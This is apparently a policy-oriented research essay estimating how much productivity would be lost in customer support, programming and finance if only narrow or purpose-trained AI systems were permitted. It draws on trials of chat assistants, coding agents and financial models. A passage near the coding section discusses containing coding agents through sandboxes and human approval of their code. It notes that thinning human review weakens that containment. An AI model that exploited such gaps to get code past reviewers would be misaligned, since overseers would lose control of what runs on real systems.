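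The workers with the assistant identified problems 7.9 per cent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 per cent shorter overall. Customers gave slightly higher ratings and came back with the same problem just as often. The effect was small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would have shortened chats by about 4 per cent. The best workers again did worse with AI. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers had to return.

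The assistant had little time to save. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, and some of the remaining time went on matters such as getting a seller's approval. The reply library may also have already captured most of the possible gain, but everyone in the trial had it, so its own contribution is unknown.

Older tools also require a lot of preparation. The support software company Intercom used to sell a scripted product called Resolution Bot, which most customers found too much work to set up, according to the research firm Sacra in *Intercom's pay-per-resolution AI play*. Its successor, Fin, uses language models to answer questions from a company's existing documents. A shop with two support workers could not afford to build a system around its own requests, as Uber could, so small businesses would probably lose a larger share of their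 gains under a strict rule.

### Agents that answer customers directly

A support worker using an AI tool can ignore its bad suggestions, but an AI agent's answers go straight to the customer. The agent also has to understand unexpected replies and decide when to give up. General models should therefore matter more for these agents than for tools that help a human worker.

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent in which a language model chose each step. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that only 5.8 per cent of chats were standardised enough for the agent. A worker who could take over supervised each chat it handled. The agent completed 35 per cent of these chats alone, so at that rate it could have handled about 2 per cent of all chats without help.

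Giving workers the agent shortened eligible chats by 17 per cent on average, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Chats that the agent completed alone took 65 per cent less time than comparable chats with a worker, but their ratings were 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the agent communicated, since it seemed to solve problems as well as people did. When a worker took over only after the system had detected frustration, chats lasted 41 per cent longer than comparable chats handled only by a worker, and customers were more likely to return. The agent freed some of the workers' attention for other customers, whose chats became slightly shorter and received slightly better ratings.

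Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went much further. Its assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the company's support chats, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜 in *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026). In February 2024 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and predicted it would improve that year's profit by $40 million. In 2025 the company began hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that it had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs, according to Bussewitz (2026) in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*.

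Other companies have also reversed or regretted AI-related job cuts, though the figures cover all kinds of jobs. Careerminds, which helps people who have lost their jobs, surveyed 600 human resources staff in February 2026. 字母榜 reports that about 36 per cent of the companies that had made AI-related cuts had since refilled more than half of the positions. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites some studies in which roughly a third of companies rehired some staff or regretted replacing them. Bussewitz cautions that nobody knows how common such reversals are. They are a reason to discount the savings that companies announce at launch, including Klarna's 700 jobs, when estimating the losses from a ban. They are little help in deciding whether companies should fine-tune their models, because a customer who wants to talk to a person may be just as unhappy with a fine-tuned chatbot.

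### Tuned and untuned models

In 2024 Intercom switched Fin from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's Claude, and the new version resolved 51 per cent of customers' problems on average, according to Fortune (2024). Intercom later replaced the general models with Apex 1.0, a model it had trained specifically for customer service. VentureBeat reports that Apex resolved 73.1 per cent of problems without a human, compared with 71.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 69.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

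Among 1,000 customers, Apex would leave 20 fewer for human staff than the best general models in the comparison. That is a small advantage, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. According to the Fin website, Apex has also improved, with version 2.0 achieving 8.6 per cent more confirmed resolutions than the first. All these figures come from Intercom, which sells the tuned model. Still, they suggest that a company can replace a leading general model with a specialised one without losing resolutions. The switch may also save money, since Intercom claims in *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* that Apex was faster and cheaper than every frontier model it tested.

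The figures do not show how much of Apex's performance came from fine-tuning, because they compare it with other companies' models rather than with its own base model. General models had also improved a great deal in the meantime. Fin's resolution rate rose from 51 per cent in 2024 to about 71 per cent with later general models, although some of that increase may have come from changes in Intercom's other software or its mix of customers.

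Intercom built Apex from an existing model whose weights anyone can download, according to Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*, and has not disclosed which one. It was very likely a general language model. If so, Apex would be legal under a rule that permitted domain-locked deployments but illegal under one that permitted only purpose-trained systems, even though VentureBeat describes it as small and "purpose-built". To comply with the stricter rule, Intercom would have to train a new model on little besides support conversations, and its results with Apex don't indicate how many problems such a model would resolve.

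## Programming, from code-trained assistants to general agents

Programmers were using AI at work before ChatGPT appeared, and the first assistant many of them tried was narrower than the chatbots that later helped writers and consultants. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, launched Copilot in June 2022. Copilot suggested the next few lines of a program as someone typed, and ran on Codex, an OpenAI model specialised in code.

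For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers shortly before the launch to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and paid them more for finishing sooner. About half, chosen at random, had Copilot. The others could search the web and consult Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a saving of 56 per cent. Because the sample was so small, the true saving could be anywhere from 21 to 89 per cent. The researchers, most of whom worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, checked only that the code passed twelve automatic tests.

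*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covers the everyday work of 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company picked at random who would get Copilot first. Each week, programmers who took up Copilot completed 26 per cent more pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to a shared program.

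That average is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 6 to 46 per cent. Of the three companies' separate results (27, 18 and 54 per cent), only Microsoft's 27 is clearly different from zero. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42 per cent of the participants. When Cui and colleagues included that trial's incomplete data, the combined gain fell to 21 per cent. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the programmers never tried Copilot, so the gain per employee was smaller than the gain per user.

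### What Codex owed to a general model

OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning its general GPT models on public code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested it on 164 new Python problems, each with a description in English and automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8 per cent at the first attempt. GPT-3, the general model behind the customer support assistant, solved none. The largest free model from Tabnine, a leading autocomplete tool of the time, solved 2.6 per cent.

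A rule that permitted only purpose-trained systems would have banned Codex, because it began as a general model. But OpenAI might have lost very little by complying. Chen and colleagues expected a general model's knowledge of English to help Codex understand programming problems, and were surprised to find that starting from one only made training faster. Models trained on code from the beginning did just as well. They suggest that their 159 gigabytes of Python code may have been enough to make the earlier training unnecessary. Programmers also write comments in English in their code, so a model trained only on code still learns some English.

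If so, a legal substitute for Copilot could have kept nearly all the gain seen in the early trials, as long as the regulator accepted "writing code" as a single task. Copilot is the clearest case so far of a large measured gain that did not depend on a general model.

A later result points the other way. According to *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), the developers of Code Llama, Meta's code model, found that fine-tuning a general model worked better than training the same architecture on code alone with the same budget. The two findings are compatible because a general model's head start matters when the budget is tight but may stop mattering once a developer can do enough training on code. However, both findings concern models that wrote short pieces of code, and programmers now ask for much more.

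### How general models overtook the specialists

Within a few years, general models were writing better code than Codex, and OpenAI found that they could also beat its own specialised system. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three systems. The first, o1, was a general model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for good answers) to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 that OpenAI specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The third, o3, was o1's general successor.

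OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 extra training on hard programming problems, and its engineers designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The procedure ran them on test inputs, grouped those with identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit human contestants had.

Specialising helped o1. On Codeforces, a contest website that rates its competitors, the extra training raised its rating from 1673 to 1807, and the procedure raised it further to 2214. But o3 reached 2724 without such a procedure. At the Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the middle of the field. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same six problems with the same limit of 50 submissions, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI simply submitted the 50 attempts, out of about a thousand, on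 which o3 had done the most computation.

During training, o3 learned some of the methods the engineers had built by hand. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was correct, o3 often also wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs.

The comparison between specialist and generalist was unfair because o3 was newer and had received more reinforcement learning. Both systems also came from general models, so a strict ban on such models would have ruled out o1-ioi as well as o3. The result shows that a better general model can outperform an older one that was specialised with great effort. It doesn't show how well a code-only model would do with o3's budget and training methods.

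Hand-built procedures are still useful to anyone who has to work with a weaker model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes reaching the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, by generating many programs and then grouping and ranking them. A company that had to use a capped general model could recover some of the lost performance in the same way.

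It would probably recover less on ordinary software, which rarely comes with a clear set of tests for telling good programs from bad. General training carried over to such work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, OpenAI's o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points without a specialised selection procedure.

### When general models slowed experts down

By 2025 many programmers were using general models through coding agents, which can search a program's files, edit them, run the result and try again. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the first careful trial of these tools on real work, found that they made programmers slower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers for the study. They brought 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source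 projects they had worked on for about five years. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. When the programmers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

In one trial, programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. Economists and machine learning researchers had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

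METR's trial avoids two weaknesses of earlier studies. One is testing programmers on a simple web server, which resembles so much published code that a model has an unusual advantage. The other is counting pull requests, which can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, programmers described each real task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so splitting the work could not affect the result.

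The projects were a hard test for the tools because they averaged over 1.1 million lines of code and the programmers already knew them well. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and complained that it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. A model trained only on code and a broader general model would both have had this problem. Becker and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on a project's own code could help. A company could also do this under a rule that permitted only domain-locked deployments.

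METR started a second trial in August 2025, with better tools and 57 programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten people from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less. Both results could be due to chance. METR thinks they probably understate the speedup, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI would speed up most. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

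People's reluctance to give up a tool suggests that they find it valuable, but the first trial showed that they can badly misjudge it. In a METR survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey respondents and trial participants were different people, so both results could be right, but METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial participants' mistake.

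### From more code to more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of heavy use of general agents at a medium-sized business software firm. It follows 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

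Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise may have had other causes, so the researchers compared programmers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same month who had not. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. That figure is still uncertain because the tools were not assigned at random, and having more work may lead programmers to use AI more. The gain was about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, though the difference could be due to chance. This pattern fits METR's finding that AI struggled in large, mature projects.

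The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and a growing share added features or fixed bugs, so the increase in pull requests reflected more than the same work split into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated reviews became far more common. The firm did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, though it is a crude measure of quality. Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 a month per programmer between July 2025 and April 2026, a cost that a count of pull requests leaves out.

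A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), used GitHub records of over 100,000 programmers to measure how much of the extra code reached users. It matched people who adopted AI tools with people who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete a task alone.

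| What the researchers counted | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 30% |

Even the number of software releases may overstate the benefit. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps had generally appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where AI might have helped more.

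Code review seems to be one of the main obstacles to producing more software with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and found that AI made programmers more productive at coding, but the companies' software output did not increase as much. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

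[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1 per cent more from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. Its estimated value is about 0.25, which is low and makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is one half, 2.8 times as much code (an increase of 180 per cent) produces only 24 per cent more finished output, and even an unlimited supply would produce only 26 per cent more. The true limit is less strict, because programmers would in practice move time saved on coding to reviewing, which the model does not allow for.

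Software therefore makes up less of the forfeited share than the growth in coding suggests. An estimate based on the 180 per cent figure would count unfinished and unused code as lost wealth. The 30 per cent rise in releases is a better starting point, although a release can be anything from a trivial fix to a new product. Earlier tools may have had a far smaller effect across the profession. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research that estimated a productivity gain of 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers.

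### What a code-only rule would keep

If the law permitted models trained on code, including its comments and documentation, but not on general text, companies could still have autocomplete, since Codex apparently did not need its general training. Demirer and colleagues find that autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. Adding agents brought those figures to 180 and 30 per cent. If the code-only rule preserved only autocomplete, it would keep about 22 per cent of the gain in commits and a third of the gain in releases.

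The retention rate is higher for releases because review is a bottleneck. Once reviewers have more code than they can handle, a tool that writes even more adds little finished output. In the example with *θ* at one half, 40 per cent more code yields 14 per cent more finished output, which is more than half the gain from the much stronger tools. The loss from a code-only rule would therefore grow if agents became good enough for companies to release the agents' work with little review.

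The one-third figure is rough and could be too high or too low. Later versions of autocomplete may have depended more on general models than Codex did, in which case a code-only version would retain less. But developers of code-only models could also go beyond autocomplete by using reinforcement learning, because rewarding a model for writing programs that pass their tests requires no knowledge of the world. This might produce a capable agent for well-defined jobs, such as making a program faster or moving it to another programming language.

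The contest problems and the Codex tests specified exactly what the program should do, but a programmer often starts with a customer's complaint or a manager's vague request. Suppose a shop asks for software that pays its staff correctly when they work overnight on a public holiday. The programmer has to find out what the law and the contracts require, notice which cases they leave open, and ask the right person about those. A code-only model might have been trained on many payroll programs, but it would have learned the rules only as earlier programmers had coded them.

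A company could work around this by having people turn each request into a precise specification for the model to implement. Skilled programmers would lose the least, since they already do much of this. People who rarely write code would lose more, because they depend on a model that understands ordinary requests. At the firm with the doubling target, managers' pull requests rose by about 86 per cent when they adopted AI, the largest increase of any group. Much of that gain might disappear under a code-only rule.

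A rule that also permitted domain-locked deployments would preserve nearly everything professional programmers have gained, because it would allow a general model sold only for software development. A ceiling on computing power would fall somewhere in between. Codex would be well under such a ceiling. Its largest version had 12 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of code, which took about 7 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

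The loss from capping agents could be considerable. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes AI models. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task and nobody worked without AI, so it does not give a retention rate. If the same result would have taken 16 hours without AI, a rule that allowed Opus 4.6 but not Fable 5 would retain 69 per cent of the time Fable 5 saves, or 90 per cent if it would have taken 40 hours.

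### Whether a coding agent is narrow

Calling a coding agent a narrow system has some appeal because it serves one occupation, its makers sell it for one purpose, and much of its work can be tested automatically. Under a licensing system like ControlAI's, a company could declare "software development" as its product's purpose and sector.

But an agent that can write and run programs can do almost anything a computer can. A bookkeeper could ask it to write a program that matches invoices to payments, run the program and list the discrepancies. The agent would have done an afternoon's bookkeeping while staying within its declared purpose of programming. It could analyse a drug trial or search a network for weaknesses in the same way. METR's pilot task was ordinary programming, but it was also AI development of a kind that ControlAI would probably forbid.

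Filtering by subject works better for a telephone company's support chatbot than for a coding agent, because customers ask the chatbot about a limited range of subjects. Software can be about anything, so a coding agent that refused to work on accounting, medicine or network security would be useless to companies that write software for those fields. The developer could block some dangerous requests, but this would still leave all other uses permitted.

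Training the agent only on code would help somewhat, since it would probably write poor letters and give poor medical advice. But it might still be excellent at finding security flaws, which depends mostly on understanding code. It could therefore pass as a purpose-trained system while being dangerous in the field that worries regulators. Aguirre's three properties describe this case better than the training data does. Autocomplete has little autonomy, because it proposes a few lines and a person decides whether to use them. An agent that plans a job, runs its own programs and corrects its mistakes has far more, whatever its developer trained it on.

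Regulators could therefore accept autocomplete as narrow and treat agents as general systems. Judging by the release figures, that would put about two-thirds of the gain at risk, though some of that share would remain if capped agents stayed legal.

They could also limit where an agent's programs run. Chen and colleagues tested Codex's programs in a sandbox, a closed environment with a firewall that blocked access to other computers, because code from a model can do damage when it runs. Some agents already work on a separate virtual machine and submit a pull request for a person to approve. These limits keep most of the benefit of having an agent write and test code, although an agent without network access could not look up current documentation or test a program against a live service.

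Isolation of this kind depends on the person who approves the code, because approved code leaves the sandbox and runs on real systems. At the firm that doubled its output, about a third of pull requests no longer had a human reviewer by the end of the study, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. A regulator who relied on human approval to contain coding agents would have to require more of it, which would slow down review, the stage that already limits the gain.

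## Finance, where BloombergGPT was compared with GPT-4

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model specialised in finance. Bloomberg's analysts had been collecting financial documents for about forty years, so few companies were better placed to build one. Other researchers soon gave GPT-4 many of the tests Bloomberg had used, which makes finance one of the few fields with a direct comparison between a large specialised model and a large general one.

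### A specialist trained on half general text

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters. To train it, Bloomberg assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text, so only 51 per cent of the collection was financial. Even the financial half was broad, since four-fifths of it was pages from websites with financial information, and the rest was news, company filings, press releases and Bloomberg's own articles. The general half included Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and court opinions.

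Bloomberg wanted a model that was good at finance and could also handle its wide variety of tasks. Most of its applications are in finance, and small models trained only on scientific or medical text had beaten larger general ones in those fields. But a general model can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and Wu and colleagues expected varied training text to help with that. Some of this text was also useful in its own right, because Bloomberg has teams that work on legal documents and software. The researchers compared BloombergGPT with other organisations' models, not with a version trained only on the financial half of the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the general half contributed.

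Bloomberg compared BloombergGPT with GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM, general models that it could run itself. BloombergGPT had the best score on four of five public financial tests. It averaged 63 points, against 54 for BLOOM, which has more than three times as many parameters. On Bloomberg's own tests of sentiment (whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country), it scored 62, against 36 for the best of the other three. On general tests it mostly matched or beat models near its size, but it usually did worse than GPT-3. BloombergGPT was therefore closer to a general-purpose model with extra financial training than to a purpose-trained system, and a rule that permitted only purpose-trained systems would probably have banned it.

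### GPT-4 on the same tests

In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), Li, Chan and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan tested OpenAI's models on eight datasets covering five kinds of task. They used Bloomberg's published scores for BloombergGPT because the company had kept the model private. For each dataset, they also included a small model trained or fine-tuned for that task. The table gives GPT-4's best result across prompt styles. The tests use different measures of accuracy, so scores are comparable only within a row.

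| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment toward a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sentiment of tweets about shares | – | 72 | 72 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identifying how two named things are related | – | 47 | 56 |
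| Calculations from company reports | – | 78 | 69 |
| Calculations over a series of linked questions | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests given to both models and lost narrowly on finding names. The comparison is inexact, partly because the headline test had six categories instead of Bloomberg's nine and Wu and colleagues had deliberately avoided tuning their prompts. But such differences are unlikely to explain gaps of more than 30 points on news sentiment and linked calculations.

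Size could explain much more. By the usual rule of thumb, BloombergGPT took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations to train. Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4 is more than a hundred times that. The results show that a much larger general model can beat a specialist, but not that a specialist of the same size would lose. It is unclear whether anyone would build such a specialist. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million, so at the same price per operation, a financial model on GPT-4's scale would cost around $300 million. Its developer would also need far more financial text than Bloomberg had.

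Wayne Barlow, Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, said in 2026 that BloombergGPT was a research model and that no Bloomberg product uses it, according to A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*. ASKB, the new assistant in the Terminal (Bloomberg's data service for investors), combines commercial models, models with downloadable weights and smaller models that Bloomberg builds itself, partly for speed. ASKB is largely a domain-locked deployment, and it draws on Bloomberg's archive to answer questions.

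### Why small models win when the answers are fixed

The small models in Li and colleagues' table were cheap even by 2023 standards. The news sentiment test used FinBERT, a version of Google's language model BERT adapted to financial text. FinBERT roughly tied with GPT-4, as did the small models on the other two sentiment tests. Small models clearly beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines and identifying names and relations.

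Each of these tasks has a short list of permitted answers and a supply of human-labelled examples. The correct answer also depends on conventions that general training doesn't teach. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented Bloomberg headline about Elon Musk adding features to Twitter. A system that marks names has to decide whether to include Bloomberg when it is only the source, whether "Mr." is part of Musk's name, and whether Twitter is a company or a product. Sensible people could disagree about all three. Training on labelled examples teaches a small model the test makers' choices, while GPT-4 has to infer them from a handful of examples.

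The advantage disappears when the training examples come from a different kind of text than the test. The model that scored 83 on finding names was trained on financial agreements similar to those in the test. The same kind of model scored 17 when trained on a general collection, less than half of what GPT-4 scored with no examples.

Calculation is different because nobody can list the possible questions in advance. To work out how fast a company's profit grew, a model has to find the right figures in tables and text, choose the operations and carry them out in order. GPT-4's score on single questions rose from 69 to 78 when Li and colleagues had it write out its reasoning. ChatGPT did worse than the specialised calculation model overall, but on problems with more than two steps it scored 32 per cent and the specialised model scored 23. ChatGPT also made elementary mistakes, such as finding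 three correct figures but adding them up to a total $1 billion too high. Human experts scored about 90 on both calculation tests.

### Newer models on the old tasks

General models have improved a lot since then, but small models still do well on tasks with a fixed set of labels. *FinLoRA* (Wang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model from Meta, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. The tuned model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by 86 to 81 on news sentiment, 88 to 73 on financial tweets and 98 to 52 on finding names in text. GPT-4o won one of the four sentiment tests by 67 to 54. The FinLoRA website also lists results for FinGPT, an open project that fine-tunes general models on financial text. FinGPT scored 86 on news sentiment and 97 on headlines, compared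 with 51 and 82 for BloombergGPT.

Fine-tuning doubled Llama's average score across the 19 datasets, from 37 to 75, but that exaggerates how much finance the model learned. Before tuning, Llama scored 13 per cent on the first-level exam for chartered financial analysts. Guessing would have scored about 33 per cent, because each question has three options, so the untuned model must often have failed to answer in the form the test required. Tuning helped less on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports, and GPT-4o stayed ahead. Wang and colleagues blame the messy scanned documents in that test, since tuning helped a great deal with reports in which companies had tagged each figure for computers to read.

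FinBERT has also outscored GPT-5 on Financial PhraseBank, a standard collection of news sentences, by 92.4 per cent to 85.6 (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, *FinSentLLM*, 2025). This result probably overstates FinBERT's ability. A widely used version of it was fine-tuned on Financial PhraseBank (*Hybrid News Sentiment Engine*, 2026), so it may have been tested partly on sentences it was trained on.

More recently, Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, compared three versions of FinBERT, each fine-tuned for one task, with GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model that was given no examples. FinBERT was right more often on all three tasks: 93 per cent of the time against Luna's 81 on sentiment in analysts' reports, 92 against 78 on recognising statements about the future, and 99 against 94 on sorting sentences by environmental, social or governance topic. Huang and Yang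 helped create FinBERT, and these are the tasks it was trained for. A stronger general model, or Luna with examples, might have closed some of the gap.

Most of Luna's trouble with statements about the future came from vague forecasts that could apply to almost any company. It correctly recognised only 53 per cent of these, compared with FinBERT's 91, though it did better than FinBERT on specific forecasts, at 89 per cent to 81. Luna could evidently recognise a forecast, but it didn't draw the line between a vague forecast and a plain statement where the labellers did, and that line is again a convention. A hospital's fine-tuned model has beaten larger general models in much the same way.

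General models can still be the better choice when labelled data is scarce. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) found that small general models could outperform FinBERT with very little or no task-specific training data. Financial fine-tuning also helps less when the work requires reasoning. In *BizCompass* (2026), it improved answers to simple knowledge questions but added little on harder questions about tables. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. DianJin-R1-7B, a small finance-tuned model, scored about 16 per cent, better than its base model but far behind GPT-4o's 48 per cent.

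### Agents that do an analyst's research

FinBERT produces only a label, so it cannot attempt much of an analyst's work. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) tests AI agents on research questions an analyst might get. The best model in the original study answered 46.8 per cent correctly, and did much better at looking things up than at building financial models. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.4 per cent on an updated version, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*.

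Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, which has 927 questions, is harder. An answer can earn partial credit but gets nothing if a crucial fact or figure is wrong (*Thomson*, 2026). By mid-2026 no model had scored above 58 per cent overall. In the two hardest categories, financial modelling and precedents, the best score was 23 per cent.

Samaya AI, which builds research agents for investors, has published a broader test. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) contains 220 questions, such as what four electricity companies had said over the past year about growth in demand. Three language models checked each answer against an average of about 50 criteria. With a standard set of financial tools, Claude Fable 5 met 49.2 per cent of the criteria, the highest score for a general model. Samaya's own system met 56.0 per cent at less than half the cost.

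Samaya had an advantage, though. Its experts wrote more than 4,500 questions, and it kept the unpublished ones partly to develop its own products, so it could practise on questions its competitors had never seen. The evidence that tools matter is easier to trust, because it comes from testing the same model with different tools. Claude Opus 4.8 met 33 per cent of the criteria with web search alone and 45 per cent with the financial tools. Replacing it with the stronger Fable 5 added only four percentage points.

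Under a rule that permits domain-locked deployments, a general model confined to investment research could keep its financial tools and would probably do at least as well as an open-ended assistant. A moderate ceiling on capability might not reduce performance much either. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, scored 46.4 per cent, less than three points behind Fable 5.

A rule that permitted only purpose-trained systems would do much more damage here. It would still allow classifiers such as FinBERT, at least the versions that learned language from financial documents. Ordinary software could still calculate standard ratios from the tagged figures in company reports. But a person would have to decide which companies to compare, read what their executives said and write the report. About a third of the questions in *FrontierFinance* are requests for financial data, and the rule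 would probably preserve more of the gain on those than on the rest.

### What the models cost

Wang and colleagues spent about $15 on low-rank adaptation of Llama, a tiny fraction of what Bloomberg spent. But the $15 covered only the last step, because Meta had already paid to train Llama. Under a strict rule, a bank that wanted a finance-only language model would have to pay for all of the model's training, as Bloomberg did, and pay again when the model became outdated. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) notes that specialised models have often become obsolete soon after a new generation of general models appeared.

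A classifier is much cheaper to train, but people have to label the examples. Financial PhraseBank has 4,845 sentences, and five to eight people judged each one. That is roughly 24,000 to 39,000 judgements for a single question with three possible answers.

Specialised models used to make up for this by being far cheaper to run. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* cites estimates that GPT-4 cost 300 to 500 times as much per document as FinBERT and took 20 to 40 times as long. The difference hardly matters for most firms now. Liu and colleagues paid two to five cents to classify a thousand English sentences with Luna, so a million would cost at most about $50. Research agents are still expensive by comparison. In Samaya's test, Fable 5 cost about $4 per question and Kimi K3 about 90 cents.

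### From accuracy to profit and saved time

More accurate labels do not necessarily make anyone money. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to predict from tweets whether a share would rise or fall the next day. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Luna scored 0.564 at predicting from a company's conference call whether its next earnings would beat forecasts, while simply averaging FinBERT's sentiment scores gave 0.561. The models saw only text, and traders have other information. Still, banning general models could sacrifice very little on these tasks, because the gains were so small.

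Results from official filings are similarly mixed. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), finance-tuned models as a group were slightly better than general ones at predicting share returns over one period and no better over another, and general models had the best individual scores. Koijen and Levy, in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, come closer to measuring something investors would pay for. With their AI system, they could explain nearly 20 per cent of the variation in price reactions to company news, up from 8 per cent. To profit from such an explanation, an investor would still have to act before the price moved.

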